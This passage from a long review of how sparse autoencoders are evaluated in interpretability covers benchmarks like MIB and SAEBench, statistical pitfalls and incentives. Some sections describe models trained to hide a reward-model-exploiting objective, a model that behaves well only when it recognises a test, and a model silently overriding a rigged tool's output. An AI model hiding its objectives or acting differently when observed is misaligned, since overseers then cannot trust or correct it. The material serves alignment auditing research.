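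With the linear probe at 0.999, no SAE could have shown an advantage. The result still supports using a linear probe for such a detector, but its implications for SAE quality are less clear. Smith and colleagues list several possible explanations, including that the SAEs never learned the relevant concepts, that misleading patterns have their own latents, and that "harmful intent" isn't a combination of a few simple concepts. Only some of these are faults in the SAE, and Smith and colleagues say they became less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform a linear probe.

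They gave more weight to the general pattern. Other teams had found SAEs worse than simpler methods at steering, probing and unlearning, and the few wins over proper baselines were on narrow problems, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). They argued that if SAEs were a large advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs win. The team made SAE research a lower priority, but said that SAEs were still worth having and that others should work on the method's known flaws.

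In December 2025, the team made this a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up full reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal, and now recommends that most projects have a proxy task. A proxy task is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a real safety goal. A task qualifies only if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to that goal.

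The main reason is that researchers easily fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 lowering SAEs' reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but couldn't say what a lower but still substantial error let anyone do. It believes it learned far more from tasks such as probing and unlearning, where SAEs could fail visibly. It also cites Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero because the model could tell it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Despite the work put into SAEs, they didn't produce a better direction for this than the usual steering methods.

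*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that responds only to open admissions such as "I should lie now" could pass a test but miss strategic deception. Some readers objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, without an application in mind, and one commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have met a requirement to show practical use. The team concedes that this might be right and wants part of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven research. The objection matters for SAEs because a young method can perform worse than mature ones for years before it becomes useful. It supports continuing the research but doesn't provide a way to tell whether a new SAE is better than an old one.

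### Finding a planted flaw

The team still favours SAE research when the task is an auditing test. Researchers train a flaw into a model, and an investigator has to find it without being told what it is. The researchers know the right answer, as they would in a synthetic benchmark.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a test to evaluate a new tool from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA has one language model that turns an activation into a paragraph of text and another that turns the paragraph back into an activation. The pair is trained to reconstruct the original activation accurately. Like an SAE, an NLA needs no labelled concepts, but its output is ordinary prose.

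The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

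The investigator, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the target and, depending on the condition, use an SAE, an NLA or a search of the training data. It had to write a report on the root cause, which meant establishing that the model knew its habits were documented flaws in reward models, not just noticing the chocolate. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, after two of the researchers had graded 22 by hand and adjusted its instructions until its verdicts matched theirs.

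According to Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), investigators with an NLA and no access to the training data found the root cause in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that SAEs didn't reliably raise the success rate in any condition. The SAE had latents for individual quirks, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none that led investigators to the general idea of exploiting reward models.

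The comparison wasn't quite even. Both tools were trained on generic text that didn't include the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the target model, which had already been trained on them. The SAE had no such advantage. In an earlier Anthropic study, investigators succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own training data and failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the successful SAE may have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. When their own investigators could search only the pretraining data, ordinary search worked well and an NLA added nothing.

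Starting from the target is an advantage of NLAs, and someone auditing a real model would use it. But the result is better evidence about one SAE, on one layer, with one kind of training data, than about whether SAEs in general can reveal hidden motives. The layer matters for NLAs too, since those trained on a later layer produced text about individual quirks but not about reward models.

Ranking SAEs with this test would also require many attempts. Suppose investigators succeed 3% of the time with one SAE and 6% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an organiser would need about 750 audits with each SAE, each a long investigation by an AI agent. Fewer would be needed if the flaw were easier to find or if investigators got partial credit for coming close. The organiser would also need several target models, because a single hidden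 motive might happen to suit one SAE.

### Concepts that nobody has named in advance

Most of these tests specify the concept beforehand and give the supervised methods labelled examples of it. Defenders of SAEs argue that this misses the purpose of an SAE, which is to reveal things nobody thought to look for. Someone who can already collect examples of harmful requests doesn't need to discover the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods work only for concepts known in advance. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but recommends building a dataset when there is something definite to study. Its examples of discoveries include latents that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, and signs that a model plans ahead.

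In the experiments on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE latents for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any probes, so an SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect performance.

Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent for punctuation separated the two well, because the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones often ended with a space. They then showed that a simpler tool could find the same clue. When they ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they already knew what they were looking for, so the check doesn't show that anyone would have noticed the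 clue without an SAE. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

The discovery argument is therefore a fair objection to judging SAEs by AxBench and the probing studies. It is much weaker against auditing tests, in which the investigator doesn't know the answer and the tool gets no labelled examples of it. The argument also compares SAEs only with supervised methods, so it doesn't favour them over NLAs, which are unsupervised too. In the one direct comparison of SAEs and NLAs, on a discovery task, the NLA did better.

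SAEs still have some advantages that the success rate doesn't measure. An NLA sometimes invents details, and it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. An SAE needs only a matrix multiplication per token, and it can help to check an NLA's claims. In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum to solve with a calculating tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a causal analysis using SAE-type latents supported this by tracing the reply mainly to a latent for "ends in 91". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), published a month after the NLA paper, still describes SAEs as a valuable tool. No benchmark yet scores SAEs on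 how well they confirm or refute another method's explanation.

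## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and its open competition

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is the closest the field has come to a public contest. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fixed the tasks, models and scoring rules, opened a leaderboard to anyone with a method to test, and kept some of the test data private. In AxBench and each of the probing studies, by contrast, one team chose the tasks, ran every method and reported the scores. MIB covers several kinds of method, including SAEs, whereas SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other.

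### Two tracks and two test sets

MIB has four main tasks: completing the sentence about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues used, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren from a test set called ARC. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because researchers had studied them heavily, and included the less-studied last two because methods can improve on familiar tasks without improving on others. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

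The circuit localization track tests whether a method can find the parts of a model, and the connections between them, that do a task. The causal variable localization track tests whether a method can recode the model's activations so that one quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition, is represented separately. SAEs belong in the second track, which also includes RAVEL as a fifth task.

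Entrants practise on a public test set, then upload their method, and the organisers score it on a private one. This guards against tuning a method to the test examples. For the Mary and John task, the private set uses names and objects that don't occur in the public one.

The private set offers weaker protection for SAEs than for most methods. It hides new examples of the tasks, but everyone knows which quantities the organisers will test. Someone could train an SAE only on addition prompts and get a good score, which would be little evidence of whether the SAE represents anything else. The private set for the colour task also has only 50 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

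### Carrying the one

The causal variable track starts from a hypothesis about how the model does the task, written as a small program. For addition, the program is the method children learn at school. It adds the ones digits, carries a one if the sum is ten or more, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. An entrant submits a way of recoding activations and says which of the resulting features hold the carry. The organisers then test this claim on pairs of prompts. In Mueller and colleagues' example:

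1. Run the model on "17+25=". Since 7 + 5 = 12, the carry is 1, and the answer is 42.
2. Run the model on "30+47=". Since 0 + 7 = 7, the carry is 0.
3. Recode an activation vector from each run. In the first, replace the carry features with their values from the second, and leave everything else alone.
4. Turn the result back into an ordinary activation vector, put it into the first run and let the model finish.
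5. Compare the model's answer with the program's. With the carry set to 0, the tens digits give 1 + 2 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the answer should be 32.

An answer of 32 counts as a success. An answer of 42 would mean that the edit had no effect, and 77 would mean that it had copied the whole of the other sum. The score is the share of pairs on which the model and the program agree:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{F\leftarrow c}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)\,\big]$$

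$D$ is the set of prompt pairs, and $b$ and $c$ are the first and second prompts in a pair. $N$ is the language model with features $F$ set to the values they take on $c$, and $H$ is the program with variable $X$ set to the value it takes on $c$.

The result depends on which pairs are used. Half of the addition pairs are random, like the one above, and the rest differ in the carry but keep most of the sum the same, such as 27 + 64 = 91 and 21 + 60 = 81. Setting the carry to 0 in the first sum gives 81, which is also the answer to the second, so features that hold the tens digit of the answer would pass just as well as features that hold the carry. This seems to have happened with Llama, where edits to the middle layers worked on these pairs but failed on random ones. Mueller and colleagues think the edited features probably held the tens digit.

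A method could also score points on these pairs without finding the carry. An edit that changed nothing would score about 25%, because it would be right on about half of the random pairs, those where the carry is the same in both sums, and on none of the non-random pairs. An edit that copied the tens digit would score a little over 50%, because it would be right on nearly all of the non-random pairs but few of the random ones.

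### SAE latents and raw neurons

Mueller and colleagues compared five methods:

- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** uses the training pairs to learn a few directions that hold the variable. It trains them to raise the score itself.
- **Neurons** are the ordinary coordinates of the activation vector. A learned mask selects which of them to swap.
- **Principal components** are the main directions in the data, with a mask trained in the same way.
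- **SAE latents** come from two published collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, again with a trained mask.
- **The whole vector** means swapping everything.

The table gives scores for two of the variables, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The answer position variable comes from the easier ARC questions. The hypothesis is that a model first works out where the right answer is in the list, then looks up its letter. Suppose the first prompt labels its options A, B, C and D, while the second labels them E, Z, F and L and has the right answer in third place. Replacing the first prompt's position with the second's should make the model answer C, while replacing the letter should make it answer F.

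| Method | Answer position, Gemma | Answer position, Llama | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 43 (74) | 47 (72) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are "not better than neurons", but their results suggest that the latents are worse. Across all the tasks, SAE latents had a lower average score than neurons in all 16 combinations of model and variable tested, by about 7 points. In the best layer, SAE latents were ahead in three of the 16, by one point each. DAS had the highest average in 15. On answer position, SAE latents cover about a third of the range between the whole vector's score and DAS's score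 in both models, while neurons cover 61% in Gemma and 81% in Llama.

So these SAEs were worse than the raw activations for someone who already has a hypothesis and labelled pairs to test it with. Bad descriptions were part of the problem in AxBench, but they can't be the reason here, because the mask selects latents by their effect on the model's answers.

Poor latents may not be the whole reason either. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so the edited activation is

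$$x' = (W_D h' + b_D) + (x - \hat{x})$$

where $h'$ is the list of latents after the swap. The last bracket adds back what the SAE failed to reconstruct in the first prompt, which spares the model the damage from reconstruction error. But if that bracket contains some of the information about answer position, the swap leaves it unchanged.

The best-layer scores suggest that something like this happened. On answer position, SAE latents scored 70 in Gemma and 67 in Llama, while swapping the whole vector scored 74 and 72. A mask that selected every latent would have the same effect as swapping the whole vector, except for the reconstruction error. So either that error held useful information or training failed to find the best mask. The second explanation is quite possible, because an SAE's mask has many more entries to learn than a mask over neurons, and Mueller and colleagues say they didn't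 search exhaustively for good training settings. Scoring an edit that swaps all the latents would help distinguish between these explanations.

The score also ignores how many features an entry uses, so it doesn't reward sparsity, the main thing an SAE is supposed to offer. A mask that picks hundreds of neurons can tie with one that picks three latents, although the three latents would be far more useful to someone trying to understand the model. A good score for neurons also doesn't mean that any single neuron represents an answer position.

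The carry results are weaker evidence than the answer-position results. SAE latents averaged 32 in Gemma and 38 in Llama, which a method could reach without finding the carry at all. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance and the Llama results as only slightly successful. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, in which case a low score would not indicate a flaw in the SAE.

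MIB's results can't yet show which SAE design is best, because its baselines include only one collection of SAEs for each model. The format would allow this comparison if people entered different SAEs for the same model.

### Four teams and ten methods

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, made the first organised attempt to attract entries. It chose MIB as its 2025 shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same problem with the same data. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the call went out on 14 May and results were due by 1 August.

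The organisers tried to make it easy to take part. They supplied code, answered questions on a Discord server and accepted entries to the circuit track that covered only some of the models and tasks. Each team could submit twice a week, or about 22 times in total, which limited how much it could tune a method to the private score. Entering the causal variable track still took some work, because a team had to upload a trained program for recoding activations, another for reversing the recoding, and a script specifying which tokens to edit.

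Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that four teams entered ten methods. Three teams entered eight methods between them in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the causal variable track. There were fewer than four independent groups, because eight of the nine people on the causal variable team were also on one of the circuit teams. Another circuit team included Arad and Belinkov, two of the competition's organisers. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but organisers who hold a private test set would normally stay out of the ranking.

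Neither entry in the causal variable track used an SAE. Both extended DAS with a nonlinear function during training, and the one labelled "nonlinear" below also added a small neural network. These are their average scores, with the older results for comparison:

| Variable | Model | SAE latents | DAS | Orthogonal | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent (RAVEL) | Llama | 64 | 75 | 84 | 83 |
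| Country (RAVEL) | Llama | 50 | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language (RAVEL) | Llama | 55 | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Carry | Llama | 38 | 54 | 53 | – |
| Answer letter (colours) | Llama | 80 | 94 | – | 95 |
| Answer position (colours) | Llama | 58 | 77 | – | 81 |
| Answer letter (colours) | Qwen | – | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| Answer position (colours) | Qwen | – | 78 | 78 | 81 |

The team submitted nothing for Gemma, ARC or the Mary and John task. MIB has 20 combinations of model and variable in this track, so the team submitted 13 of 40 possible results for the two methods. Arad and colleagues report significant gains over DAS across tasks and models, but the large gains, of 8 to 12 points, are all on RAVEL. Elsewhere the results range from one point worse than DAS to four points better, which could easily be noise on a test with 50 questions.

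Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible enough recoding can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. They call for more controls, and an obvious one would be to train the same recoding on a language model with random weights. An SAE learns its latents without seeing the variable, so it has much less opportunity to learn the variable itself. A leaderboard that uses one score for both kinds of method may therefore rank SAEs below recodings that have done so.

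The circuit track also had gaps. In the main results, one method covers nine of the 11 combinations of model and task, and the other four cover three each. Arad and colleagues say there is "no clear winner" in this track, because the two metrics rank the methods differently. One gives high scores to circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model. The other gives high scores to circuits that behave like the full model, which means including components that work against the right answer. A method that combined four existing ones did best on the first metric, and one that filtered out connections with inconsistent effects was especially strong on the second. SAEBench avoids a single ranking for a similar reason.

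The private test set also did less than it was supposed to. Arad and colleagues label their circuit scores as private-set results, but the baseline figures match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public set. Most baselines score about the same on both sets, so the error probably changes few conclusions, but it makes very small leads over a baseline meaningless. The competition's list of datasets also gives only one test set for RAVEL, where the largest gains were, while every other task has a public and a private one.

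### After the first round

The leaderboard stayed open, and in November 2025 Arad and colleagues invited more entries. It is unclear whether any have arrived, and no comparable report of later results seems to have been published. BlackboxNLP doesn't seem to have held a second MIB round in 2026. Its organisers, who still included Mueller, Arad and Belinkov, announced a different kind of event.

In the Reproducibility Challenge, BlackboxNLP (2026) asked participants to pick a published paper and check whether its findings hold up. They could try stronger baselines, remove parts of the method, test other models or use other metrics, and the organisers welcomed negative results. The call cites several critical findings about SAEs and other methods, along with a more favourable paper in which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue that SAEs are good for steering if one selects the right latents. This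 format suits SAE evaluation rather well, since many of the reversals in the field came from someone trying a better baseline or training recipe, but checking papers separately doesn't produce a common ranking.

A private test set and an open invitation were not enough to attract wide participation. This was one competition, held in the benchmark's first year with 11 weeks to enter, so it is limited evidence of what more time or publicity would do. But a private test set is mainly useful when many teams compete for a high score, and MIB had too few teams for it to matter much.

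SAE researchers had especially little reason to enter. SAEs already scored below neurons in the published baselines, and supervised methods have an advantage because they learn exactly the variables the test measures. An entrant with a better SAE would have had to train a mask for each variable and would probably still have lost to DAS. At least one group interested in SAE evaluation, Gulko, Peng and Kumar, presented a new benchmark, CE-Bench, at the same workshop instead of entering the existing one.

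## Why none of the proposals has become the standard

MIB attracted too few entrants to show which SAE design is best, but low turnout doesn't explain why the other proposals haven't shown it either. SAEBench has many users and SynthSAEBench scores SAEs against exactly known answers, yet all the results together still don't identify a best design.

| Proposal | What counts as quality | Source of the answer key | Main known defect | How SAEs fare |
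|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at a given L0 | Accurate copies of activations from few latents | The activations themselves | Favours feature absorption | Matryoshka behind BatchTopK and TopK |
| Board games | A latent for each property of the board | The moves of the game | Game models may differ from language models | Chess coverage of 0.48, against 0.98 for probes |
| Supervised dictionaries | Edits as good as those made with known features | A circuit that researchers already understand | Needs new groundwork for every task | Close to the known features, if trained on the task |
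| SynthSAEBench | Recovery of generated features | The generator | No clear carry-over of gains to real models yet | Matryoshka first in one study, last in another |
| Agreement between runs | The same latents from every seed | A second SAE | SAEs can share the same errors | 30–42% of latents shared |
| MIB | Isolating a quantity that the model computes | A hypothesis about the model's method | Ignores sparsity | Below raw neurons on average |
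| Automated interpretability | Latents that a description can predict | Recorded activations | Barely separates most designs | Most recent designs nearly tied |
| CE-Bench | Latents that respond to contrasting stories | Stories written by GPT-4.1 | Tuned to match another score | Matryoshka missing from the main comparison |
| AxBench | Detecting a named concept and steering towards it | Examples written by a language model | Wrong descriptions penalise only SAEs | Far below prompting |
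| Probing on 113 datasets | Better classifiers | Dataset labels | Covers only concepts that have labels | No average gain |
| Auditing tests | Finding a planted flaw | The researchers who planted it | Hundreds of audits needed to separate two SAEs | No reliable help |
| Random baselines | A clear lead over partly random SAEs | None needed | The choice of baseline decides the result | Usually ahead, often by a few hundredths |
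| SAEBench | Eight separate scores | Mostly dataset labels | Two scores failed an audit | Matryoshka ahead on five, behind on reconstruction |

Matryoshka SAEs rank first, last or in the middle, depending on the row. Some of this disagreement arises because researchers trained SAEs of different widths with different recipes, and because several of the scores are noisy. Better experiments would remove that part. The rest would remain even with perfect experiments, because the second column lists different definitions of quality.

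### Disagreement about the goal

Some researchers want an SAE to recover the features a model really represents, while others want latents that people can read, or a tool that does some job better than the alternatives. All of these views appeared in a short exchange on the forum LessWrong before SAEBench's paper came out. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) complained that SAEs reconstruct activations very badly, and that few people outside the field realise it because papers report loss on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than an equal rise from 4.5 to 5.0. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, the first rise is equivalent to dividing training compute by about 300, and the second to dividing it by about 8.

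The user leogao agreed but proposed a second axis, explainability, which is whether someone can state necessary and sufficient conditions for each latent to activate. Neel Nanda, a co-author of SAEBench, replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality" and guessed that SAEs could still be useful tools.

An SAE can meet one of these goals and fail another. SAEs trained on language models with random weights have latents that are easy to describe, even though those latents reflect nothing the model learned. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with matching SAEs trained on 500 million. The 5-million-token SAEs were close to the 500-million-token ones on reconstruction and sparse probing, and often had less absorption. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents in the 5-million-token SAE had a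 close match in the 500-million-token one, rising to 29% for the 50-million-token SAE.

Someone who wants a classifier would find the low-data SAE nearly as good as the full one. Someone who wants a list of the model's features would find that almost the whole list had changed. (The full SAE is not the true list either. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30–42% of latents matched between SAEs that differed in nothing but their random seed, so 29% may not be far from the most that any second run could reach.)

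The first goal also depends on the model having the right kind of features to find. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. An SAE describes an activation as a sum of directions, and its users normally assume that a stronger latent means more of the same concept. Hewitt searched for vectors that violate this assumption, so the result shows that such vectors exist, but not that the directions in a trained SAE behave this way. Hewitt also accepts that steering by addition and linear probes both work well. Still, if a direction's meaning can change with its strength, people could misread an SAE that has a perfect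 score on a metric such as MCC, which compares only directions.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards the third goal, first Google DeepMind's in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and then Anthropic's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour.

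Judging SAEs by their usefulness does not necessarily make a standard easier to agree on, because usefulness depends on the task. An SAE that helps to trace the cause of one incident may be unsuitable for monitoring millions of conversations, and linear probes and SAEs ranked in opposite orders on AxBench's detection and steering tasks.

### Is SAEBench already the standard?

In one sense, SAEBench is the standard. Chanin calls it the de facto standard in the same paper that advises against two of its measures, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* calls it "now the standard benchmark for SAE evaluation". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a different framework, which looks for latents that mix several concepts and latents that duplicate each other, but tests it on all 252 of SAEBench's published SAEs. On this view, people who complain that the field has no standard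 are confusing a standard with a perfect test. Researchers in other parts of machine learning have relied for years on benchmarks with known faults.

This is a good argument about software and baseline SAEs. A new design trained to SAEBench's recipe can easily be compared with hundreds of others, which was impossible before 2025. But SAEBench hasn't standardised the evidence a paper must present to claim an improvement. Six papers from May to November 2026, a small and non-random sample, show how much that evidence varies.

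All six used sparse probing, but the tasks and the number of latents varied. Gupte and colleagues ran 35 tasks with one, two and five latents. *Shaped SAEs* lists 36 tasks with between one and 32 latents, along with the 113 tasks from sae-probes. Vafaii and colleagues used those 113 tasks with one and five latents. Two papers can therefore both report "sparse probing accuracy" without having any results that can be compared directly.

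Papers differ even more in which measures they report besides probing. Vafaii and colleagues added RAVEL, and Gupte and colleagues added SCR and TPP. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares its designs with TopK on loss, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* covers all eight original measures. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) builds interpretable features into the language model itself instead of training an SAE afterwards. It reports sparse probing, absorption and automated interpretability, then adds SCR, TPP and RAVEL "for completeness", noting that SAEBench doesn't recommend those three for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters because the results are too noisy. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* nevertheless reports SCR and TPP for Pythia-160M, which is less than a tenth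 of that size.

SAEBench is the standard toolkit, but researchers choose which of its eight measures to use. This is partly because SAEBench keeps the measures separate and has no rule for resolving conflicts between their scores.

### How eight measures produce false wins

Suppose someone changes an SAE in a way that makes no difference to its quality, and each of eight independent measures has a 5% chance of showing a win by luck. The chance of at least one win is

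$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

This figure is an illustration, and the real one depends on what people count as a win. Chanin's thresholds for a reliable difference allow a 5% error rate across both directions, so a useless change would pass as an improvement on each measure only 2.5% of the time. The chance of at least one false win is then 18%. If a researcher instead counts any higher number as a win, a useless change would win on each measure half the time, and the chance of at least one false win is 99.6%.

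The measures aren't independent, which lowers the risk. In Chanin's audit, rankings on different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for similar ones. If the random errors in the eight scores were normally distributed and had the same correlations, the 34% would fall to about 23% for very different SAEs and 32% for similar ones. Independence is therefore a reasonable approximation when comparing small variations on one design, where real differences are smallest and luck matters most.

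A team that tries three useless changes and publishes the one that scores best has 24 chances of a false win instead of eight, which makes at least one 71% likely. The risk rises further because teams can also choose how many latents to ablate in SCR and TPP, and how many to use in sparse probing.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It compares two ways of selecting activations for a smaller training set: at random, or by picking each new activation to be as different as possible from those already chosen. Random selection did better on reconstruction, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Selecting for variety did better on automated interpretability, in 79% of matched comparisons. Neither was consistently better on sparse probing or absorption. A paper that reported only two or three of these scores could make either method look better.

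None of this shows that SAE researchers are hiding bad results, and the recent papers contain some evidence that they aren't. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that plain TopK narrowly beat its own designs on sparse probing. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* reports that its method scored worse than both kinds of SAE on automated interpretability. But when a paper omits a measure, readers can't tell whether the researchers never ran it or ran it and disliked the result. A fixed list of required scores would remove that doubt. Researchers could also name their main measure before training, or require stronger evidence on each measure when they look at all eight. For example, allowing each measure a false-win rate of 0.6% keeps the chance of any false win below 5%.

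### Two illustrations of the incentives

Nobody has adopted a common rule, even though one might help everyone. Two small models, using only invented numbers, suggest why.

In the first, group A wants true features, group B wants useful tools, and each has a test that suits its goal. Each group gains 2 from sharing a test, because they can then compare results, and 1 more from using the test it prefers.

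| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's test** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |
| **A uses B's test** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

Both groups would rather share either test than use different ones, and once they share one, neither gains by switching. But each wants the shared test to be its own. If they choose at random without coordinating, the only stable pattern is for each to pick its own test three-quarters of the time. They then share a test only three times in eight and get 1.5 each on average, less than the 2 that either would get from sharing the other's test.

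In a situation like this, a test that arrives first and is easy to use can be widely adopted even if few people think it is the best, which fairly describes SAEBench's rise. SAEBench also reduced the conflict by including scores for most preferences, so a group that wants readable latents and a group that wants clean edits can run the same software, though they still disagree about which scores matter.

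The result changes if the groups care more about their goals. If the preferred test is worth 3 extra instead of 1, and sharing is still worth 2, each group gets 3 by keeping its own test and 2 by switching to the other's, so neither switches. A shared test would still produce more in total (5 + 2 = 7, compared with 3 + 3 = 6). The more the groups disagree about goals, the less likely they are to adopt a standard voluntarily, even where it would benefit the field as a whole.

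The second model concerns maintenance. Suppose 20 groups use a benchmark that saves each of them two weeks of work a year, and maintaining it takes ten weeks a year. Maintenance then saves the field 40 weeks of work a year, but a group that does it alone spends ten weeks to save two, so each group prefers to wait for another to do it. A paper presenting a new benchmark could easily be worth more to a group than the ten weeks it takes to write, so groups that wouldn't maintain an old benchmark may still have good reason to build a new one.

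Some of the field's history fits this. Paulo and Belrose, Gulko and colleagues, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* all introduced new ways to score SAEs, but SAEBench's maintainers don't appear to have announced any change to SCR or TPP since the audit. Work on SAEBench was also concentrated. Karvonen wrote or helped write the code for seven of the eight measures, according to the list of contributions in the paper by Karvonen and colleagues.

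The model understates how much people maintain benchmarks. SAEBench gained sae-probes after publication, and Chanin used hundreds of GPU hours to check a suite he had helped create. But Chanin could publish his audit, which he could not have done with a bug fix or a warning added to the documentation.

Upkeep also has a drawback that the model doesn't include. Removing a bad measure makes new results harder to compare with old ones. This may be part of why researchers still report SCR and TPP, since a paper that drops them can't be compared with the published baselines on those measures.

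### The case against leaderboards

Some interpretability researchers don't think the field should want a common test, because they believe leaderboards work only under conditions that interpretability doesn't meet. A public test soon shows whether a new way to train an image classifier or a coding model gets more answers right. Bad ideas fail quickly, even if the researchers behind them were careless about statistics or fooled by their own hopes. Interpretability has no comparable test of whether a person has understood a network, so researchers who work as quickly and informally as the rest of machine learning lack the check that makes those habits safe elsewhere.

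The argument draws on a test of neuroscience methods in which researchers ran standard analyses on the 6502, a microprocessor that engineers understand completely. The analyses produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works. Later checks likewise reduced some of the enthusiasm for saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an input influenced a network's answer) and SAEs. On this view, researchers should instead borrow their standards from natural science. Before publishing, they should ask how they might be fooling themselves and run the test that would reveal it.

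One reply is to build the missing check by training networks to carry out a known algorithm and seeing whether an interpretability method recovers it. The microprocessor study itself recommended testing methods on systems with known answers. Critics of leaderboards like this idea but see a problem. Researchers who train the network realistically can't be sure it learned the intended algorithm, and if they force it to learn that algorithm, it may not resemble real networks. Such tests can inform a careful researcher, but a higher score isn't a reliable sign of progress.

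Experience with SAEs supports that caution. Claude quickly improved scores on SynthSAEBench, but Chanin couldn't clearly reproduce the gains on a language model, so the higher scores may not reflect better SAEs.

A more radical reply is that gradual progress is the wrong goal. On this view, safety depends on whether a model is scheming against its users, and researchers either know this or they don't. Better predictions of a network's behaviour can't replace that knowledge, since anyone can predict the behaviour perfectly by running the network. Both arguments seem wrong. In Anthropic's auditing test, an NLA made investigators more likely to find a hidden motive, which is incremental progress on a closely related problem. And running a model only shows what it does on the inputs someone thought to try, while the worry about scheming is mostly about what it would do on inputs nobody tried.

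The case against leaderboards is a strong argument against ranking SAEs by a single score but a weaker one against shared tests, which have made errors easier to find. Karvonen and colleagues found their mistake about absorption in ReLU SAEs by training better ones and rerunning the same test. Chanin could expose the faults of SCR and TPP because everyone was using the same code. Chanin also takes the suite's failures as a reason to build better benchmarks rather than give them up, because researchers can't build on improvements too small for their tests to detect. Even a scrupulously honest and self-critical researcher needs a way to tell whether version two is better than version one.

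### The return to neurons

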